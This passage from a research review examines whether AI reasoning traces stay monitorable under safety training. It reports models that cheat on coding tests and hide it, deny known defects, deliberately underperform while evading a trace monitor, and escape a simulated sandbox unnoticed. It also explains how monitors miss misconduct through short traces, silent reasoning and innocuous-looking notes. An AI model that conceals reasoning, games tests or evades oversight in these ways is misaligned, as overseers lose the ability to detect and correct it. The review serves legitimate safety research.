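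The constraint discourages the model from inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase signals a particular output. The reward also uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy or evade a specific one.

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to write shorter traces. Another model rated how complete and readable the traces were on a scale from 0 to 4. Shortening had lowered the average on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, which was not part of the repair training, it recovered 23.6%. The original loss was small, so even the larger recovery was less than 0.2 points.

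The other two tests used models that had learned to conceal misconduct. A coding model cheated on its tests and left this out of its reasoning traces, and a customer-support model denied known product defects.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: honest solutions that the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
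| Customer support: denials of a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the honest solutions. With the constraint, it still missed most of the remaining cheating. The model's behavior changed along with its traces. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model does the same thing but shows it in the trace, from "replacement", in which it reasons and acts differently. The coding model improved mainly through replacement, by writing traces that led to correct programs.

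They also applied the method to the 7B DeepSeek model, which nobody had trained to conceal anything, using harmful requests. GPT-4.1-nano read partial traces and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on HarmBench, from 64.1% to 67.4% on StrongReject and from 61.3% to 66.1% on SORRY-Bench, where guessing would score 50% on each. Unsafe responses became less common on HarmBench and StrongReject and stayed about as common on SORRY-Bench.

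The evidence that the answers came to depend more on the traces is weaker. On ethical questions, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a biasing cue. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the traces became about twice as long, so they had more passages that could affect the answer.

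### Sending information through the trace

Jia and colleagues, whose three conditions for a faithful trace came up earlier, change how reinforcement learning updates the model and leave the reward alone. They tried four versions:

- The update mask stops the answer from attending directly to the prompt while the method computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but keeps the update from strengthening direct attention from the answer to the prompt.
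- The trace gradient allows only the positions in the trace to contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- The adversarial version disturbs the activations over the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

The trace gradient gave the most consistent results. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. All four versions made the model mention the hints much more often, and the trace gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

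In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs but could earn the reward by storing the expected test answers in a table. Under ordinary training, their traces almost never showed this trick. Under every version except the gradient mask, the models still cheated, but their traces showed the trick much more often, so a monitor could see it.

Jia and colleagues also trained a 7B model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model was no less likely to follow the hints after training with the trace gradient than after ordinary training. But when it did follow a hint, the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces, whereas such traces became less revealing over the course of ordinary training. The method can therefore improve reporting of an influence that was absent during training.

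### Combining repair with an early verdict

Neither group tested its method on a model with a trained early verdict. The reward used by Anwar and colleagues would provide little training signal there. If the model is almost certain to refuse whatever its trace contains, every trace predicts the refusal equally well, as in the example where the reward is zero. Traces could still earn rewards for predicting how the model words its refusal, but if the refusal gives a false reason, the trace might come to contain the same false reason.

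The reward might also weaken the verdict. The constraint applies to what the model does after a given trace, not to how often it refuses overall. If a few traces still lead the model to comply, the reward is higher when the outcome varies with the trace, so training could make those traces more common. Unsafe behavior did not rise much in any of the three safety tests, but the model tested had not learned an early verdict.

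The method of Jia and colleagues conflicts more directly with PreSafe, because it is meant to keep training from strengthening the direct connection between the prompt and the answer, while PreSafe strengthens the connection between the prompt and the verdict. A developer could use the two methods for different requests, training the model to refuse plain requests for bomb-making instructions immediately and to reason in its trace before deciding borderline questions, such as the one about triggering thoughts of self-harm. SafeKey's query masking already does something similar.

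Either method could also help with the disguised harmful requests that PreSafe lets through. Developers can't pick out these requests in advance, so they would have to train on all the requests the model answers.

A model with a firm early verdict could still have a faithful trace if it learned to report what caused the verdict. Both repair methods encourage this only indirectly. A more direct method could insert words into the input, as Siegel and colleagues did in their experiments, and reward the model for mentioning the inserted words that changed its verdict and no others. They warn that a model trained on their measure might learn to game it, for example by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs.

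## What a monitor can still learn from the trace

If training a model to give an early verdict did make its traces less faithful, the harm to monitoring would depend on what the traces are used for. A monitor might use them to predict whether the model will refuse, to find out why a verdict was wrong, or to spot a harmful plan while the model works through a long task with software tools.

When a model reaches its safety verdict early, the trace adds little about whether it will refuse. A monitor hardly needs the trace for that, because the answer shows whether the model refused, and a developer worried about harmful answers can have a second model check each answer before the user sees it.

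The trace is likely to be least useful for finding out why a verdict was wrong. If the verdict came before the reasoning, the trace may be missing or may not give the real cause, as with the medicine whose name resembles that of an illegal drug.

Long tasks are less exposed to early verdicts, because most of the important decisions arise after the model has read the prompt. Suppose a company asks a model to find out why a program keeps failing. The request is harmless, so any early verdict would be to comply. Two hundred steps later, the model opens a file, finds a colleague's password and has to decide whether to use it. The activations over the original prompt can't contain that decision, because the password was not in the prompt. The model could still decide about the password before writing anything about it, so early verdicts might recur at every step. PreSafe trains verdicts on single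 requests, and its tests don't show whether the model would also form early verdicts at later steps.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Long tasks also tend to need written reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues gave this as the main reason to expect monitoring to work. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Google's Gemini models. They distinguish between traces that rationalize, justifying an answer the model could have given without them, and traces that compute, working out something the model couldn't do otherwise. They predicted that a model can easily leave out something that influenced its answer from the first kind, but not from the second.

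Researchers gave the models hard science questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. A simple hint named the option. A complex hint made the model calculate it, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0 and giving the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is option C. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the option that a complex hint pointed to about as rarely as they did with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, they wrote out the calculation.

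Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. Dhoot tested each model on 60 questions that the model answered correctly at least half the time without a hint, so that a wrong answer was more likely to come from the hint than from ignorance. All the models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points.

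The models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't work them out silently, or because they were less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it. Dhoot's main experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A further experiment compared how accurately each model decoded a hint with and without a trace, to measure how much it needed the trace. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, while most of the others could not. Whether a task is safe to monitor therefore depends on which model does it.

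Even so, the models that could decode a hint silently usually mentioned it in the trace. In every combination of model and hint, fewer than 30% of the traces in which the model followed the hint omitted it, and the omission rate had little or no relation to how much the model needed the trace. Dhoot notes that this openness is a habit, so training against a monitor could remove it.

For refusals, these results imply that what a monitor can learn from a trace depends on how hard the request is to understand. A model can judge a plain request for bomb-making instructions without a trace, so any trace it writes is like those for the simple hints. An encoded request that the model has to decode in writing is more like a complex hint, because the trace shows what the user wants even if it gives the wrong reason for the model's compliance.

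### Explanations that predict other verdicts

A trace can also be useful without having affected the verdict, if it helps an observer predict how the model will treat similar requests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this kind of usefulness in 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They asked each model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and had it explain its answer. They then changed up to two details, such as the patient's age, and had another model predict the new answer. The predictor made one prediction after seeing only the original question and answer, and another after also reading the explanation.

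Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, it gains 5 of a possible 25 percentage points, so the score is 0.2. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

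Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from every model improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (scores of 0.11 to 0.37). Explanations from a different model that had given the same answers helped less, even when that model was stronger. The models therefore seem to have information about their own decisions that an outsider can't guess from general knowledge. Similarly, people choosing a home could report their own priorities better than observers could infer them.

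Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. An observer who trusted that explanation would have expected GPT-5.2 to continue again when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

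The models explained either before or after answering, at random, so the main results don't isolate how informative the later explanations were. The conclusions were the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. None of the questions involved refusals, but the design would suit them well. An observer could read a model's reason for refusing a question about a medicine, then predict whether it would refuse the same question with the medicine renamed. If reading the reason makes the prediction less accurate, developers shouldn't rely on the reason.

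### Newer models need their traces less

Recent measurements of general monitorability suggest that traces are becoming less informative in the most capable models. None of them compared models with and without early-verdict training, so they can't show what such training does.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's trace can reveal far more misbehavior than watching only its actions and answers. Three months later, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tested how well 13 reasoning models can control what they write in the trace. On more than 13,000 tasks, the models had to solve a problem while following an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The most capable models followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of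 traces. They often wrote that they were failing to follow it but kept failing. Control was worse in longer traces, and in one small open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

These results were reassuring, since a model that can't keep to lowercase letters probably can't hide a plan either. But METR (2026), an independent evaluator, soon found in early experiments that further training could make open models meaningfully better at following such instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better at this than the company's earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes measurements by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

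| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about its trace (OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows an instruction about its trace (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics it can do without a trace (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The minutes refer to how long a person would need to solve competition problems that the model solves 50% of the time. UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, put Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only around the end of the decade.

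OpenAI then tested how much a monitor could learn from Astra's traces when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. The monitor did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths. Astra wrote shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, and these often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Among long traces of the same length, most of the gap disappeared.

In two of the tests where a gap remained, the results look more like rationalization. One used health questions with a patient's opinion in the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. But in Young's hint tests, the traces mentioned the influence more often than the answers did, so a monitor should read both.

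Astra also wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its trace. OpenAI had told it to attack a planted target in a test environment but hadn't told it to hide anything, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. Seeing the actions helped much less when Astra deliberately did badly on a test, because a deliberate error looks like an honest one. When OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its traces caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on one set of questions, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

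Deliberate errors and mistaken refusals both produce outputs with several possible explanations, and the trace is the obvious place to look for the right one. The comparison shouldn't go further, because a model that refuses by mistake has no reason to conceal anything.

One result supports the distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew. OpenAI gave Astra hard mathematics problems to solve secretly during programming work, choosing ones that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. Astra solved some, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk is mostly limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) objects that a model can write down innocent facts that help with a forbidden plan, just as a revolutionary can keep train schedules in a notebook that the secret police will read. A monitor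 looking for suspicious reasoning might find none, even though the model needed the trace to carry out the plan.

### Explaining the decline

OpenAI said that neither direct pressure on Astra's reasoning traces nor changes to the model's architecture explained the large increase in its control over those traces. A dispute followed over this claim. The news site The Information reported in September that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that passes the same text through some of a model's layers more than once. This lets a model complete a longer chain of reasoning before it has to write a token.

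*Astra is hard to monitor* collects the reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the technique "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", mainly because developers could extend it until models barely needed a trace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the report very bad if true, then said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was among the researchers who asked developers in 2025 to measure and report monitorability.

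The blog post's author accepts that the use of recurrent depth is limited but doubts that greater capability explains the rest. The author would have expected Astra, based on earlier trends, to manage mathematics problems of about five to nine minutes without a trace, not thirty. Control over traces also fell during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's March study but rose in Astra. Neither observation identifies another cause, and possible contamination of the mathematics problems weakens the first. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't retrain Astra without recurrent depth and compare the two versions.

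In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models can do more without a trace when the base model predicts text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls both abilities, working without a trace and controlling it, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches a similar conclusion about base models and asks all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own base models.

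UK AISI reported in December that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing a reasoning trace, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The outlet also reports that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

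In another experiment, UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the runs in which it refused, which made up 64% of its total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

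If this trend continues, it may matter more for refusals than early-verdict training does. A model that can do half an hour of mathematics in its activations can also judge most requests there. Its trace would then not affect the verdict, even if its developers never trained the verdict to come early.

### Reading the verdict and checking the action

A monitor can use a probe to read the verdict from the model's activations instead of the trace. OpenAI lists monitoring activations among the alternatives it is investigating. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that this could work, since their probe outperformed people and language models that read the traces. Running a probe takes very little computation because it needs only one weight for each number in a layer's activations. Building one takes more work because developers need many labeled outcomes and have to recheck the probe whenever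 they change the model. Outside auditors also need access to the activations, which companies rarely give.

PreSafe already trains a temporary head, which is something like a probe, and then discards it. Its developers could keep the head and compare its predictions with what the model does. Requests that the head scores as likely refusals but the model fulfils would be worth inspecting. However, the head was trained to match the teacher's verdicts, so it would miss disguised requests that the teacher also wrongly judged safe.

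Probes also raise false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Developers could use it to choose answers for a slower check, but not to block them automatically. More importantly, a probe for the verdict doesn't show the reason for it. It could show that the model is about to refuse a question about a medicine, but not that the medicine's name caused the refusal.

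A monitor that checks actions as well as text doesn't have to depend on an honest trace. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well one can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI now monitors both traces and actions whenever Astra uses tools, and says this takes significant computing power. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialized monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. In ordinary tests, though, such a monitor got less information from Astra than from Sol at most lengths.

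Watching a model's actions protects best against harm visible in those actions, including harmful answers to disguised requests. It can't explain a mistaken refusal, because the refusal is the only action. The UK AISI result also shows that watching actions alone may not be enough in a weakly protected environment. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, as saying that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now".

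### Testing before and after safety training

Developers could also measure monitorability before and after they train an early verdict, and keep the training only if the loss is acceptable. They could use the tools from *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which released most of OpenAI's test data along with code for computing the scores.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the trace. The model sometimes learned to earn its reward by cheating. It did not mention the cheating in 11.2% of these cases at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where training had no access to the trace, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which shows that the change did not come from training in general. Research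 on early verdicts needs the same kind of comparison. A test of PreSafe could compare the full method with fine-tuning on the same examples without the verdict loss.

Good safety training makes such a test harder, because it leaves fewer harmful answers to study. After PreSafe training, the 7B model would fulfil only about 17 of StrongReject's 313 requests. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 290 harmful answers from each version of the model to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share a monitor catches. To get enough, they could sample many answers to each request or use the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, which still succeed more often. They should also compare traces of similar length, since short traces explained much of the difference between Astra and Sol.

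A good score on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work elsewhere. OpenAI found that Astra, when asked, could make its cheating harder to see on one of the company's monitorability tests, but could not make itself easier to monitor. Outside reviewers can help interpret the evidence. After OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' traces during training, it investigated and concluded that this had probably done little damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the added concern.

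### Keeping a trace when the model refuses

PreSafe's training examples contain no trace for refused requests, but developers could add one. Putting it before the refusal would bring back some of the risk that PreSafe is meant to remove, since even 32 tokens of reasoning were enough to keep harmful compliance high in the original models. It would be safer for the model to refuse first and write its reasons afterwards, in a record that only the developers see, because nothing in the record could then reverse the refusal.

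The extra text takes computing time, but developers could ask for it only when users complain or for a random sample of refusals. They would also have to protect the records, because a discussion of why a request is dangerous may include dangerous details. Outside monitors would still need access to the records. UK AISI could see only summaries of Astra's reasoning through the ordinary user interface, and up to 80% of these were missing in some long tasks.

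The main limitation is that the reasons in the trace may still be false, although results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that such explanations can help an observer predict what else a model will do. Follow-up questions may also help. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's test suite, found that monitors did better when they could question a model and read the trace of its reply. But a model without access to the cause of its refusal could give the same conventional reason each time.

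Developers can test the reasons in a trace by experiment. If a model refuses a question about a medicine and its trace gives the medicine's danger as the reason, they can ask the same question about an equally dangerous medicine with an ordinary name. If the model answers, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, and the name probably caused the refusal. Each check takes only a few extra requests, although someone has to think of the right replacement.
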